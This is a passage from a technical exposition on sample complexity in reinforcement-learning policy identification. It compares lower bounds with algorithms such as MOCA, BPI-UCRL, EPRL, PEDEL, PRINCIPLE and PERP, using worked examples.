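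2. Taking a2 in s0 loses at least 1, so the learner can do it at most C₁K^α + C₂ times on average. All other visits to s2 come from a1, and there are at most pK of them on average.
3. So pK + C₁K^α + C₂ must be at least of order log(1/δ)/Δ₂². If pK is the largest term on the left, K must be at least of order log(1/δ)/(pΔ₂²).

The same argument for s1 adds log(1/δ)/Δ₁². MOCA's leading term is of order log(1/δ)(1/Δ₁² + 1/Δ₂²), up to logarithms, and doesn't depend on p. The difference can therefore be arbitrarily large when p is small.

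The result requires the number of visits needed, log(1/δ)/Δ₂², to be large compared with C₂ and with C₁^{1/(1−α)}/p^{α/(1−α)}. Otherwise, the learner can explore s2 deliberately and still keep within its regret limit. For regret of order √K, the second quantity is C₁²/p. In the two-step example, C₁² is of order H³SA = 48, so C₁²/p is 4,800, while log(1/δ)/Δ₂² is only 300. A learner that only has to keep its regret below √(48K) could make the roughly 1,900 extra trips to s2 by about episode 12,000. So a worst-case guarantee doesn't by itself prevent good exploration. Optimistic algorithms explore s2 too little because they stop choosing a2 in s0 once it clearly looks worse, which also keeps their regret far below that limit.

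AMB has the same weakness, although it isn't optimistic in the usual sense. Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that AMB takes only actions that might still be optimal. After it eliminates a2 in s0, it reaches s2 only by chance.

The comparison also assumes that the learner needs to find the better action in s2, but it needs to only if ε is below 0.001. Wagenmaker and colleagues give a second family of problems, in which rarely visited states matter at almost any tolerance. Each problem has S states at the second step and S + 1 actions. At the first step, action a⋆ gives a reward of 1 and leads to state i with probability about 2^{−i}, while action a_i gives no reward and always leads to state i. At the second step, the average reward is 0.9 for a⋆ and 0.1 for every other action.

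For any ε, a⋆ leads to one of these states with probability of order ε, with a constant large enough that a wrong choice there makes the policy more than ε suboptimal. The learner needs on the order of S samples in that state to tell S + 1 actions apart. A low-regret learner almost always takes a⋆ at the start, so it gets about one sample every 1/ε episodes and needs at least on the order of S log(1/δ)/ε episodes. This lower bound holds for ε from 2^{−S} up to a limit that depends on the regret guarantee. MOCA can go straight to each state and finds the optimal policy in a number of episodes polynomial in S.

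With ε = 2^{−S}, the number of episodes the low-regret learner needs grows exponentially in S. MOCA needs only polynomially many, but the polynomial is large, because its exploration rounds take of order S³A²H⁴ log³(1/δ) episodes. Ignoring constants, for S = 20 and δ = 0.05 this is about 1.5 billion episodes, while the lower bound for low-regret learners is about 63 million. For S = 40, MOCA's figure is about 46 billion and the lower bound is about 130 trillion. MOCA's guarantee therefore shows the exponential advantage only when the problem is fairly large and ε is tiny.

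### An optimistic algorithm that returns a policy

Optimism is much simpler than MOCA's exploration, and it works well on some problems. The algorithm BPI-UCRL, which Emilie Kaufmann and others proposed in 2021, combines optimistic exploration with a stopping rule. Tirinzoni and colleagues gave it the first instance-dependent bound for an optimistic algorithm that identifies a policy. Let n be the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s at step h. The bonus is

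b_h(s,a) = (H − h + 1) · min{√(β/n), 1},

where β grows like log(SAH/δ) + S log n. The factor H − h + 1 is the largest reward the learner can still collect. The algorithm computes the upper estimate Q̄ with the formula at the start of this section, and a lower estimate Q̲ in the same way, but subtracting the bonus. It limits both to values between 0 and H − h + 1.

In every episode, the learner plays the policy that maximises Q̄. It stops when the upper and lower estimates of the optimal value at the start differ by at most ε, and returns the policy that maximises Q̲. If the estimates are valid, the optimal policy has value at most the upper estimate and the returned policy has value at least the lower one, so the returned policy is within ε of optimal.

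The bonuses are conservative. In the two-step example at δ = 0.05, the bonus for an action in s2 takes about 45,000 samples to fall to 0.05, which is half the gap. This is partly because the formula allows for errors in the estimated transitions even at the last step, where there are no transitions to learn.

Tirinzoni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, BPI-UCRL returns an ε-optimal policy after a number of episodes of at most order

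H⁴ Σ_{h,s,a} (log(SAH/δ) + S·L) / (p_min · max{Δ_cond, ε}²).

Here L is a logarithmic factor, Δ_cond is the conditional return gap, and p_min is the smallest positive probability with which any deterministic policy takes a in s at step h. The explicit constants are 720 for the first term in the numerator and 1,729 for the second. MOCA's measure depends instead on the highest probability of reaching a state.

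### The target trick

In bandits, proofs usually count how often the learner samples each action. In an MDP, this is awkward because the learner can play a policy many times without reaching the state in question. Tirinzoni and colleagues count something else. In each episode, they look at all combinations of state, action and step that the current policy has a positive probability of visiting, and call the one with the largest bonus the target. The learner doesn't need to reach the target in that episode. The proof assumes that all the estimates are valid, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and then goes as follows:

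1. Every episode has at least one target, so the number of episodes is at most the sum, over all combinations, of the number of times Z that each is the target, plus one.
2. From any state, the policy the learner plays loses at most twice the expected sum of the bonuses on the rest of its path. This is because the policy maximises Q̄, which is at least Q⋆, and the difference between Q̄ and the policy's true value comes only from the bonuses and estimation errors no larger than the bonuses.
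3. Suppose the target is (s,a,h). The policy takes a in s at step h with positive probability, so by the definition of the conditional return gap, it loses at least Δ_cond from some state it can reach. It visits at most H combinations from there on, none with a larger bonus than the target. So Δ_cond ≤ 2H·b_h(s,a).
4. Each time (s,a,h) is the target, the policy visits it with probability at least p_min. After Z such episodes, the learner has at least about Z·p_min/2 samples of it, so its bonus is at most of order H√(β/(Z·p_min)).
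5. Adding the inequality in step 3 over all Z episodes gives Z·Δ_cond ≤ 8H²√(βZ/p_min), and so Z ≤ 64H⁴β/(p_min Δ_cond²).
6. As long as the algorithm hasn't stopped, the upper and lower estimates at the start differ by more than ε. The same argument with ε in place of Δ_cond gives Z ≤ 144H⁴β/(p_min ε²).

Summing the smaller of the two limits over all combinations gives the bound. Because β contains the logarithm of the number of episodes, the last step is to solve the resulting inequality for that number.

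The two-step example shows why p_min appears. When the learner takes a1 in s0, its policy visits s2 with probability 0.01, so the learner may target an action in s2 for 100 episodes, on average, to get one sample of it. Tirinzoni and colleagues conjecture that no optimistic algorithm can avoid the dependence on p_min in the worst case, because the best policy that visits a state may also be the one that visits it least often.

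For the two-step example with ε = 0.01, the sum of 1/(p_min · max{Δ_cond, ε}²) is about 1.03 million. Nearly all of it comes from a1 in s2. The optimal policy takes this action, so its conditional return gap is zero and its term is 1/(0.01 × 0.01²) = 1,000,000. Even without the factor H⁴, the sum exceeds the worst-case rate H³SA/ε² of 480,000. Both guarantees hold, but the general guarantee for BPI-UCRL is tighter here than the instance-dependent one.

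Some of the samples are needed because of the stopping rule, not optimism. The learner stops only when it has estimated the optimal value to within ε, so it has to sample the actions on the optimal path about 1/ε² times, however bad the alternatives are. MOCA can stop as soon as it has ruled out every alternative.

### Deterministic transitions

If transitions are deterministic, a policy reaches a state either always or never, so p_min is 1 for every state that the learner can reach. An optimistic learner that still estimates a high value for some state is certain to reach it the next time it tries. The conditional return gap also equals the deterministic return gap, which is the loss of the best policy that takes the action, so the learner doesn't use samples to tell nearly equal actions apart in states that only bad policies reach.

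Suppose the motorway in the two-step example never closes. Taking a2 in s0 now loses 0.4, and the two actions in s2 have return gaps of 0.4 and 0.5. The two actions in s2 together contribute only about 10 to the sum, compared with 200 in the gap-visitation complexity. All the combinations outside the optimal path add up to about 42. The two optimal actions still contribute 1/ε² each because of the stopping rule.

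A learner that knows the transitions are deterministic can do better still. One visit shows where an action leads, so the bonus has to cover only the noise in the immediate reward. It no longer needs the factor H − h + 1 or the term S log n in β. The bound then becomes of order

H² Σ_{h,s,a} log(1/δ)/max{Δ_det, ε}²,

where the sum covers the states that the learner can reach. Tirinzoni and colleagues show that this is within a factor of H³ of their lower bound for deterministic problems, up to logarithms. The proof suggests where the three powers of H come from. A policy's loss can be as large as H bonuses together, and squaring this gives H². The remaining factor arises because the target trick counts only one combination per episode, although an episode supplies samples of H combinations.

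H³ is 8 for the two-step example, but 1,000 for a problem with ten steps. Tirinzoni and colleagues expect that removing H³ will require exploration that tries to cover many under-sampled combinations in each episode. For problems with random transitions, they suggest combining exploration like MOCA's with a rule that eliminates actions according to return gaps, but they don't know how to do this.

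## The least any algorithm must pay on a given problem

On the two-step example with ε = 0.01, MOCA's measure is about 263 and BPI-UCRL's is about a million, ignoring constants. We need a lower bound for the particular MDP to tell how much of each number is due to the problem and how much to the algorithm or its analysis. Al-Marjani and colleagues derive one as in the bandit case, by finding the most similar problem with a different answer and calculating how much evidence is needed to rule it out. They assume Gaussian rewards with variance 1 and consider only alternatives with the same transitions.

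### Changing rewards until a rival wins

Suppose the learner must return an exactly optimal policy, and all optimal policies have the same visitation probabilities w⋆. Take a rival policy π that loses Δ(π) > 0. Let d_h(s,a) = w_h^π(s,a) − w_h^⋆(s,a) be the difference in how often the two policies use an action, and let u_h(s,a) be the amount by which the alternative problem changes that action's mean reward. The derivation has five steps:

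1. With fixed transitions, the value of a policy is the sum of its visitation probabilities times the mean rewards. Changing the rewards by u therefore improves the rival, relative to the optimal policy, by Σ d·u. The rival wins once this sum exceeds Δ(π).
2. A sample of an action whose mean differs by u gives evidence u²/2. If the learner takes each action n_h(s,a) times on average, the total evidence against the alternative is Σ n·u²/2.
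3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ d·u)² ≤ (Σ d²/n)(Σ n·u²). So any change that makes the rival win produces evidence of at least Δ(π)²/(2 Σ d²/n). The cheapest change makes u proportional to d/n, which alters rewards most where the two policies differ most and the learner has the least data.
4. By the change-of-measure inequality, a correct learner needs evidence of at least log(1/(2.4δ)) against every such alternative.
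5. Write n = E[τ]·ρ, where τ is the number of episodes and ρ is the average visitation probability over the learner's episodes. Some exploration policy has exactly these probabilities, so the learner can do no better than the best ρ.

Rearranging gives

E[τ] ≥ 2 · min_ρ max_{π: Δ(π)>0} Σ_{h,s,a} (w_h^π(s,a) − w_h^⋆(s,a))² / (ρ_h(s,a) Δ(π)²) · log(1/(2.4δ)).

The bound holds for every δ. Actions that the optimal policy and a competing policy take equally often drop out of the sum, so the bound requires data only where the two policies differ.

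### The bound on the two-step example

In the example, the optimal policy takes a1 everywhere, and the algorithm must rule out five alternatives. Let x be the share of episodes that reach s1, so 1 − x is the share that reach s2.

The rival that takes a2 only in s2 differs from the optimal policy by 0.01 on each of the two actions there, and it loses 0.001. If the learner divides its visits to s2 equally between the actions, the bound for this rival is

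2 · 0.01² · 4/(1 − x) / 0.001² = 800/(1 − x).

For the rival that takes a2 only in s1, the difference is 0.99 and the loss is 0.198, which gives

2 · 0.99² · 4/x / 0.198² = 200/x.

The larger of the two is smallest at x = 0.2, where both equal 1,000. The other three rivals need fewer episodes at this split, so the lower bound is 1,000 log(1/(2.4δ)), or about 2,120 episodes at δ = 0.05. The 20/80 split is the same as in the earlier calculation, but 1,000 is four times the earlier 250 because that calculation left out constants.

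The probability of 0.01 cancels in the formula for s2 because, when the optimal policy rarely visits a state, the state's effect on the value and the loss from a mistake there shrink by the same factor. If the motorway closed on one trip in a million, the lower bound would still be 1,000 log(1/(2.4δ)), since the learner would still have to find the better action on the side roads. If the motorway never closed, the rival that differs only in s2 would also be optimal, and the constant would drop to about 238. A change in the problem that is too small to matter in practice can therefore make exact identification much harder.

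### Accepting a small loss

For ε above 0, the learner may return any policy within ε of the best. Suppose it returns π_ε. This is a mistake only in an alternative problem where some rival π beats π_ε by more than ε. The rival currently trails by Δ(π) − Δ(π_ε), so the rewards must change enough to make up that difference and then ε more. The rest of the derivation is the same, except that the learner can also choose the answer that is easiest to verify. Al-Marjani and colleagues prove that, as δ goes to 0, the expected number of episodes divided by log(1/δ) is at least

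2 · min_{π_ε} min_ρ max_π Σ_{h,s,a} (w_h^π(s,a) − w_h^{π_ε}(s,a))² / (ρ_h(s,a) (Δ(π) − Δ(π_ε) + ε)²),

where π_ε ranges over the deterministic policies within ε of the best.

In the example, both the optimal policy and the one that takes a2 only in s2 are good enough at ε = 0.01. The optimal policy is slightly easier to verify. An alternative problem must now shift the difference by 0.011, instead of 0.001, to make the rival in s2 better by more than 0.01. The same data therefore gives the learner 121 times as much evidence, so the rival's requirement falls from 800/(1 − x) to 6.6/(1 − x).

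For the rival in s1, the requirement is 2 · 0.99² · 4/x / 0.208², or about 181/x, which is lowest when nearly every episode goes to s1. But the learner must also check that the side roads are not the better choice in s0, which requires some episodes that take a2 there. The best compromise is to send about 83% of episodes to s1 and 17% to s2, and to take a1 in about 68% of the visits to s2. This gives a constant of about 219.

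For each tolerance ε, the table lists the requirement for each rival under the best exploration policy for that tolerance. The numbers are multiples of log(1/(2.4δ)) for ε = 0 and of log(1/δ) for ε = 0.01.

| States where the rival takes a2 | ε = 0, with 20% of episodes reaching s1 | ε = 0.01, with 83% of episodes reaching s1 |
|---|---|---|
| s2 | 1,000 | 45 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 219 |
| s1 and s2 | 990 | 217 |
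| s0 | 235 | 219 |
| s0 and s2 | 150 | 219 |

Some of the samples the bound requires at ε = 0.01 are for s0, where the rewards are zero but are treated as unknown. If the learner knew they were zero, the constant would be about 203.

A larger tolerance ε never increases this bound, because it gives the learner more acceptable answers and makes each alternative easier to rule out. The constant is about 398 at ε = 0.001 and about 116 at ε = 0.1. The gap-visitation complexity, by contrast, can increase as the tolerance grows.

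The theorem is restricted to very small δ because a problem can have several correct answers. For each acceptable policy π_ε, the proof shows that the probability of the learner stopping too early and returning π_ε goes to zero, then adds up these probabilities. If a large share of the shop's 5²⁰⁰ policies were acceptable, the sum would be useless until log(1/δ) reached several hundred. At δ = 0.05, 219 log(1/δ) is about 660, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner needs that many episodes.

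### Estimating differences between policies

The formula also has a more direct interpretation. Suppose the learner knows the transitions and estimates each policy's value by weighting the average observed rewards by the policy's visitation probabilities. The estimated difference between two policies' values then has variance Σ d²/n, because errors in a reward estimate cancel when both policies collect that reward equally often.

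The cancellation can be very large. After 1,000 episodes with the 20/80 split, the estimated value of the optimal policy in the example has a standard error of about 0.12. The estimated difference in value between that policy and the one that takes a2 in s2 has a standard error of about 0.0007. The learner can therefore compare two policies whose values differ by 0.001 long before it can estimate either value to that accuracy.

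To check that π_ε is good enough, the learner must determine the sign of V^{π_ε} − V^π + ε for every rival policy π. It can do this once the confidence interval for V^{π_ε} − V^π is narrower than about half of Δ(π) − Δ(π_ε) + ε. After K episodes under a fixed exploration policy, n is about K·ρ. Solving for K gives the lower bound, up to a constant factor.

Al-Marjani and colleagues prove that their intervals hold for all policies and all times at once, which requires wider intervals. After t episodes, the squared width is proportional to 4 log(1/δ) + 12SH log(A(1 + t)). In the example, with δ = 0.05 and t = 1,000, the first term is 12 and the second is about 550. A learner using these intervals would get close to the lower bound only for extremely small δ.

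### When the learner must also learn the transitions

Because the derivation keeps the transitions fixed, it accounts only for the episodes needed to learn the rewards. A learner that starts without knowing the transitions may need many more. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a two-step problem.

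In the start state, action a1 gives a reward of 1 and leads to state X with probability 2p, to state Y with probability p, and otherwise to a state with no reward. Actions a2 and a3 give no reward there; a2 always leads to X, and a3 always leads to Y. Only a1 gives a reward in X and only a2 gives one in Y, and both rewards are 1. The learner must choose between two given policies that both take a1 at the start. The first continues with a1 everywhere and has expected return 1 + 2p, while the second takes a2 in X and Y and has expected return 1 + p.

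The two policies differ only in X and Y, and a learner can choose to reach either state through a2 and a3. If it goes to X in two thirds of its episodes and to Y in the rest, and splits its visits to each state equally between the two rewarded actions, then Σ d²/ρ is 36p². The gap is p, so the ratio is 36 for every p. (Narang and colleagues give a limit of 15, but they don't divide the visits to a state between its actions.) The bound includes a factor of 2, so rewards alone give a lower bound of 72 log(1/(2.4δ)), or about 150 episodes at δ = 0.05.

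But the learner never takes a1 at the start in those episodes, so it can't find out whether a1 leads more often to X or to Y. If the two probabilities were swapped, the second policy would be better. Each try of a1 gives evidence of only

2p log(2p/p) + p log(p/2p) = p log 2

against the swapped problem, and no other action gives any. The learner therefore needs at least log(1/(2.4δ))/(p log 2) tries of a1, which is about 3,100 for p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. With a tolerance ε just below p, the number of episodes grows like 1/ε, while the bound from rewards stays constant.

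The example depends on the learner having to choose between two policies. If it could return any policy, it would take a1 in X and a2 in Y, which earns 1 + 3p whichever way round the probabilities are, so it would have no reason to estimate them. The example therefore proves that the number of samples needed to learn the rewards isn't always enough to choose from a given set of policies, but not that the bound is too low when every policy is allowed.

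Narang and colleagues also show that in contextual bandits, the number of episodes needed to learn the rewards is enough to learn a good policy, up to logarithms and lower-order terms. The same holds, up to factors of H, in MDPs where actions don't affect transitions. In these problems the learner can't make rare states more likely, so by the time it has enough reward samples from them, it has also seen how often they occur. In the example with X and Y, a learner that could only take a1 at the start would need at least (24/p) log(1/(2.4δ)) episodes to learn the rewards, many more than it needs to learn the probabilities.

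### A bound that covers rewards and transitions

For a bound that covers both, the alternatives must include problems with different transitions. Kone and Jamieson state this version for exact identification when the optimal policy is unique:

E[τ] ≥ T(M) log(1/(2.4δ)), where

1/T(M) = max_w min_{M′} Σ_{h,s,a} w_h(s,a) [KL(R_h(s,a), R′_h(s,a)) + KL(P_h(·|s,a), P′_h(·|s,a))].

Here w ranges over the visitation probabilities that some policy can produce. M′ ranges over the MDPs where M's optimal policy is not optimal and every transition possible in M is still possible. R and R′ are the reward distributions in M and M′. T(M) is the characteristic time, which plays the same role as T⋆ in bandits.

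The formula describes a game in which an explorer picks a policy to collect as much evidence as possible, and an adversary picks the alternative problem against which that policy collects the least. For any one alternative, the explorer's task is an ordinary planning problem in which the reward for each action is the evidence it provides.

The characteristic time also limits how fast a Bayesian learner can become certain. Suppose the learner starts with a prior over MDPs and updates it after each episode. Kone and Jamieson prove that its posterior probability that the true optimal policy is suboptimal can't shrink faster than about exp(−t/T(M)) over t episodes, however the learner explores.

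In the two-step example, T(M) is still 1,000. The adversary does best by making a2 better in s1 or s2, which only a change in rewards can do because these states come at the last step. Making a2 better in s0 could involve new transitions, but the learner can rule out such alternatives with about a quarter as much data. After 10,000 episodes, the probability of error under the learner's own beliefs is therefore about e^{−10}, or 0.00005, at best.

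The general bound has no simple formula. With fixed transitions, a rival policy's advantage is linear in the rewards, so the smallest change has a closed form. When both transitions and rewards can change, the value of a policy contains products of transition probabilities and rewards from several steps, and the minimisation is no longer convex. Tirinzoni and colleagues point out that this makes such bounds hard to interpret and to turn into algorithms.

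### Deterministic transitions and minimum flows

The cost of learning transitions is small when they are deterministic, since at most SAH episodes reveal them all, whatever δ is. For this class, Tirinzoni and colleagues proved a lower bound in 2022, before the general one. They consider each combination of state, action and step separately, and ask how much its reward would have to rise for the best policy through it to become the best overall. For Gaussian rewards with variance σ², the learner must visit each combination on average at least

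c_h(s,a) = σ² log(1/(4δ)) / (4 max{Δ_h^det(s,a), Δ_min^h, ε}²)

times, where Δ^det is the deterministic return gap. If all policies within ε of the best take the same action in the same state at step h, Δ_min^h is the smallest positive return gap at that step. Otherwise it is zero.

These requirements don't directly give the number of episodes, because each episode visits one combination at every step and can't jump between distant states. To account for this, Tirinzoni and colleagues draw the MDP as a network. The nodes are the states at each step, and each action is an arc to the state it leads to. Let η_h(s,a) be the number of episodes that use an arc. The least number of episodes is the solution of this problem:

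- Minimise the total number of episodes leaving the start, Σ_a η_1(s_1,a).
- Every arc must get enough visits, so η_h(s,a) ≥ c_h(s,a).
- At every state after the start, as many episodes must leave as arrive.

The objective and constraints are linear in η, so this is a linear program. It is called the minimum-flow problem because the episodes behave like water in a network of pipes where each pipe needs a minimum flow.

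For example, suppose ten actions at the start all lead to one state with a single action, and an eleventh leads to a second state with ten actions. If every policy is equally good, each action in each state needs the same number of visits, n. The ten actions leading to the first state need 10n episodes between them, and the ten actions in the second state need another 10n, because no episode can include actions from both groups. The total is 20n episodes, whereas counting visits to the 11 actions at each step separately would give only 11n.

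By a general theorem about flows, such an argument always gives the exact answer, because the minimum flow equals the largest total requirement over all cuts. A cut divides the network into a part containing the start and a part containing the end, and counts only the arcs that lead from the first part to the second. The largest cut in this example puts the start and the second junction on one side, so 20 arcs cross it. In general, the minimum flow lies between the largest total requirement at any one step and the sum of the requirements over all steps.

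If the motorway never closes in the two-step example, then at ε = 0 each action in s1 needs 6.25 log(1/(4δ)) visits, a1 in s2 needs about 1.6 log(1/(4δ)), and a2 in s2 needs log(1/(4δ)). Each action in s0 needs about 1.6 log(1/(4δ)) visits, which the same episodes provide. The minimum flow is therefore about 15 log(1/(4δ)), or 24 episodes at δ = 0.05.

For the same problem, the bound with the constant 238 gives about 500 episodes. Both bounds are valid, but the one from Al-Marjani and colleagues is stronger here, partly because it allows alternative problems with small changes spread over every reward on which two policies differ. These are harder to detect than one large change to a single reward. However, the flow bound needs only one requirement per arc instead of one per policy. For a problem of the shop's size, that means at most 1,000 requirements instead of up to 5²⁰⁰.

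Tirinzoni and colleagues also prove a worst-case lower bound for deterministic transitions, of order SAH² log(1/δ)/ε², which is a factor of H smaller than the general worst-case rate. For a deterministic problem of the shop's size with ε = 0.1, the bound is a million episodes instead of ten million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

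## Algorithms that come close to the lower bound

Tirinzoni and colleagues gave an algorithm that nearly attains their lower bound for deterministic transitions. For random transitions, the algorithms with the tightest general bounds take far too long to run. Algorithms that run quickly have either looser bounds or guarantees that hold only as δ goes to 0.

### Eliminating actions by the paths that use them

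The algorithm for deterministic transitions is EPRL, short for elimination-based PAC RL. It assumes that the learner already knows the transitions, so only the rewards are uncertain. To bound the value of a path, it adds up the average rewards along the path, then adds or subtracts a bonus √(β/n) for each action. Here n is the number of samples of that action, and β grows like log(n/δ). Each episode goes as follows:

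1. Choose a policy with a sampling rule, play it, and update the averages.
2. For every remaining action, find the highest upper limit among the paths that use it. Drop the action if this is below the highest lower limit of any path.
3. Stop if no state has more than one action left, or if the upper and lower limits of every remaining policy differ by at most ε.

MOCA compares actions only by the rewards that follow them, but EPRL compares whole paths. If the motorway in the two-step example never closes, EPRL can drop both actions in s2 as soon as it is clear that the side roads are worse, without finding out which action is better.

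In odd-numbered episodes, the sampling rule plays the policy that visits the most under-sampled actions, even if reaching them requires taking eliminated actions. In even-numbered episodes, it plays the remaining policy with the widest interval, which keeps the algorithm optimal in the worst case. Tirinzoni and colleagues prove that the rule for odd-numbered episodes, without solving the minimum-flow problem, samples every remaining action again in at most about 2(log H + 1) times the minimum number of episodes.

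The total is the minimum flow that visits each action at least on the order of H² log(1/δ)/max{Δ_det, Δ_min, ε}² times, up to logarithms. Here Δ_det is the action's deterministic return gap, and Δ_min is the smallest positive one, or zero if there are several optimal paths. When at least two optimal paths share no actions, this matches the lower bound up to H² and logarithms as δ goes to 0. The elimination test solves one planning problem per remaining action, so the computation per episode grows with the square of the number of reachable combinations of state, action and step. For a deterministic problem the size of the shop's, that is up to a million operations, although the learner could run the test less often.

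The bonuses are wide in practice. With the motorway always open, rewards of variance 1 and δ = 0.05, a rough calculation suggests that EPRL drops a2 in s1 after about 15,000 samples of each action, while the lower bound is about 500 episodes. Much of the excess comes from the reward in s0. Both paths start with a1, so this reward can't affect which path is better, but the test counts its uncertainty twice. Leaving out this uncertainty would reduce the number of samples to about 4,700 per action.

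Tirinzoni and colleagues compared EPRL with BPI-UCRL on ten random problems with two states, two actions and three steps, using 25 values of the tolerance ε for each. When ε was large relative to the smallest gap, BPI-UCRL needed fewer episodes, by a factor of at most three. When ε was small, EPRL needed fewer by several orders of magnitude, because it could stop once it had eliminated the alternatives. Always playing the policy with the widest confidence interval often worked better than the sampling rule with the better guarantee, which did better on only two of the ten problems.

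### Eliminating whole policies

With random transitions, a policy no longer follows a single path, so Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design*, eliminate whole policies instead. Their algorithm, PEDEL, also works for problems with linear features, but in the tabular case it starts with a list of all deterministic policies and repeats these steps, halving the tolerance each time:

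1. Explore until the data are good enough to estimate the value of every remaining policy to within the current tolerance.
2. Estimate each policy's visitation probabilities and the mean rewards, and combine them into an estimated value.
3. Remove every policy whose estimated value trails the best by more than twice the tolerance.

The first step is a problem of experiment design. If the learner takes action a in state s n_h(s,a) times at step h, the error in a policy's value has a variance of order Σ w_h^π(s,a)²/n_h(s,a). PEDEL looks for the exploration policy that minimizes the largest such sum. It can't compute this policy because the transitions are unknown. Instead, it finds the policy π that is hardest to evaluate under the current mix of exploration ρ, and gives each state-action pair an artificial reward of (w^π(s,a)/ρ(s,a))². Then it runs a low-regret algorithm on these rewards,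 adds the resulting visits to the mix, and repeats.

The leading term of the bound, for tabular problems, is log(1/δ) times

H⁴ Σ_h min_ρ max_π Σ_{s,a} w_h^π(s,a)² / (ρ_h(s,a) · max{Δ(π), ε, Δ_min}²),

where Δ_min is now the smallest policy gap among the alternatives to one optimal policy. This resembles the lower bound, except that the numerator contains a policy's own visitation probabilities instead of their difference from those of a good policy. Al-Marjani and colleagues prove that it is at most 8H⁵ times the lower bound plus 4H⁶/max{ε, Δ_min}².

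The additional term matters in the two-step example at ε = 0.01. PEDEL has to estimate the optimal policy's value to within about 0.01, which takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 episodes at each step. If we leave out H⁴, PEDEL's measure is therefore about 20,000, compared with 219 for the lower bound and 263 for MOCA's measure. Al-Marjani and colleagues show that the term disappears, up to powers of H, if the near-optimal policies behave differently enough from each other. In the example they don't, because the two best policies differ only in s2, which they reach in 1% of episodes.

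Wagenmaker and Jamieson prove that neither PEDEL's bound nor MOCA's is always better. Comparing policies is easier when every wrong policy loses a lot but some states have nearly equal actions. It is easier to compare actions when every wrong action loses a lot but the learner rarely reaches the state where the choice matters, as with s2.

PEDEL's main drawback is its list of A^{SH} policies, which is far too long to store even for the shop. A longer list also increases the number of episodes, because the confidence intervals must hold for every policy at once. This adds SH log A to log(1/δ). For the shop at δ = 0.05, SH log A is about 322 and log(1/δ) is about 3.

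Al-Marjani and colleagues also point out that PEDEL seems to assume that ε is at most of order H/(SAH)^{3/2}. For larger ε, it can need SAH times as many episodes as its measure would give. For the shop, SAH is 1,000 and the limit on ε is about 0.0003.

### Replacing the list with linear constraints

A learner can avoid the list by working with visitation probabilities, because the probabilities that policies can produce are exactly those that satisfy linear constraints like the ones in the minimum-flow problem. The algorithm PRINCIPLE, from Al-Marjani and colleagues, uses this to eliminate policies without listing them:

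1. In phase k, collect visits to each combination of state, action and step in proportion to 2^k times the highest probability with which any remaining policy visits it.
2. Use linear programming to find the highest estimated return among the visitation probabilities that the data cover well. Subtract a margin of error to get a lower limit on the optimal value.
3. Add the constraint that a policy's estimated return must be at least this limit, and move on to the next phase.

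The constraint rules out bad policies implicitly. PRINCIPLE stores only the constraints, whose number grows linearly with SAH, and its running time is polynomial.

To collect the visits, PRINCIPLE uses a subroutine called CovGame, which treats exploration as a game between an adversary and an optimistic learner. The adversary puts most weight on the combinations with the fewest visits so far, and the learner treats those weights as rewards. MOCA's exploration handles each step separately, which adds a factor of up to H. CovGame avoids this factor because its weights change gradually and cover all steps together. The number of episodes it uses is within constant and logarithmic factors of the minimum needed for the required visits, plus the episodes needed to learn the transitions.

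The leading term of PRINCIPLE's bound is log(1/δ) times

H³ min_ρ max_{h,s,a} max_π w_h^π(s,a) / (ρ_h(s,a) · max{ε, Δ(π)}²).

For a given policy and step, the visitation probabilities w sum to 1, so the sum of w²/ρ in PEDEL's bound can't exceed the largest ratio w/ρ. PRINCIPLE controls the largest ratio because it can compute that ratio efficiently. Its bound can therefore be better than PEDEL's by at most powers of H.

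Those powers can matter on small problems. In the two-step example at ε = 0.01, the measure without H³ is about 11,000, so PRINCIPLE has the smaller bound. PEDEL's measure adds up the episodes needed for the two steps, but PRINCIPLE covers both with the same episodes. Al-Marjani and colleagues also give a family of problems where PRINCIPLE improves on MOCA. Ignoring hidden constants, PRINCIPLE's term would be about 170 times smaller than MOCA's for S = 20, A = 5, H = 10, ε = 0.01 and the largest gap the family allows.

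As Al-Marjani and colleagues state the theorem, PRINCIPLE's sample bound grows linearly in log(1/δ), up to logarithms of log(1/δ), although Kone and Jamieson criticise it for growing too fast with log(1/δ). The second-order terms are still large, including one that grows like 1/ε and depends on how hard it is to visit every combination once.

### Learning one policy and then only the differences

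PEDEL and PRINCIPLE estimate the value of each policy separately, although the differences between policies can be much cheaper to estimate. Narang and colleagues' example with states X and Y showed that the differences alone aren't always enough, so their algorithm PERP also learns how one reference policy behaves. In each round, it does the following:

1. Choose a reference from the remaining policies, so that comparing the others with it takes as few episodes as possible.
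2. Play the reference many times and count how often it reaches each state.
3. Explore so as to estimate rewards and transitions where the remaining policies differ from the reference.
4. Estimate each policy's value relative to the reference, remove those that trail the best by more than eight times the current tolerance, and halve the tolerance.

PERP computes the differences in visitation probabilities step by step. Two policies reach different states at the next step either because they were already in different states or chose different actions in the same state. Because the reference policy's visit counts come from actual episodes, errors in the estimated transitions affect only the part where the policies differ.

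The leading term of the bound is, up to logarithms,

H⁴ Σ_h min_ρ max_π Σ_{s,a} (w_h^⋆(s,a) − w_h^π(s,a))² / (ρ_h(s,a) · max{ε, Δ(π)}²) + H max_π U(π, π⋆)/max{ε, Δ(π)}².

Here U measures how much the comparison with the reference depends on which states the reference happens to reach. At each state on the optimal policy's path, choosing π's action instead of the optimal one and following π afterwards loses some value. U is the expected sum of the squares of these losses. Without the squares, the sum would be the policy gap.

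In the two-step example at ε = 0.01, the first term is about 137 without its H⁴ factor, compared with about 20,000 for PEDEL, and U/max{ε, Δ(π)}² is about 1. In the example with X and Y, where the gap between the two policies is p, the U term is 3H/p and PEDEL's corresponding term is at least H/p². For p = 0.001 and H = 2, the U term is 6,000 and PEDEL's is at least 2 million. Narang and colleagues prove that their leading terms never exceed PEDEL's, apart from powers of H and logarithms.

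But PERP also needs on the order of poly(S, A, H)/max{ε, Δ_min}^{5/3} episodes, where the polynomial is unspecified. At ε = 0.01, 1/ε^{5/3} is only about 4.6 times smaller than 1/ε², so the polynomial factor can easily make this term the largest.

PERP still lists every policy, so it takes too much computation when the learner may return any policy. It suits problems with only a few policies to choose from, such as a booking site comparing five ways of ranking its listings. Narang and colleagues leave open whether every algorithm's sample count must include the U term on every problem.

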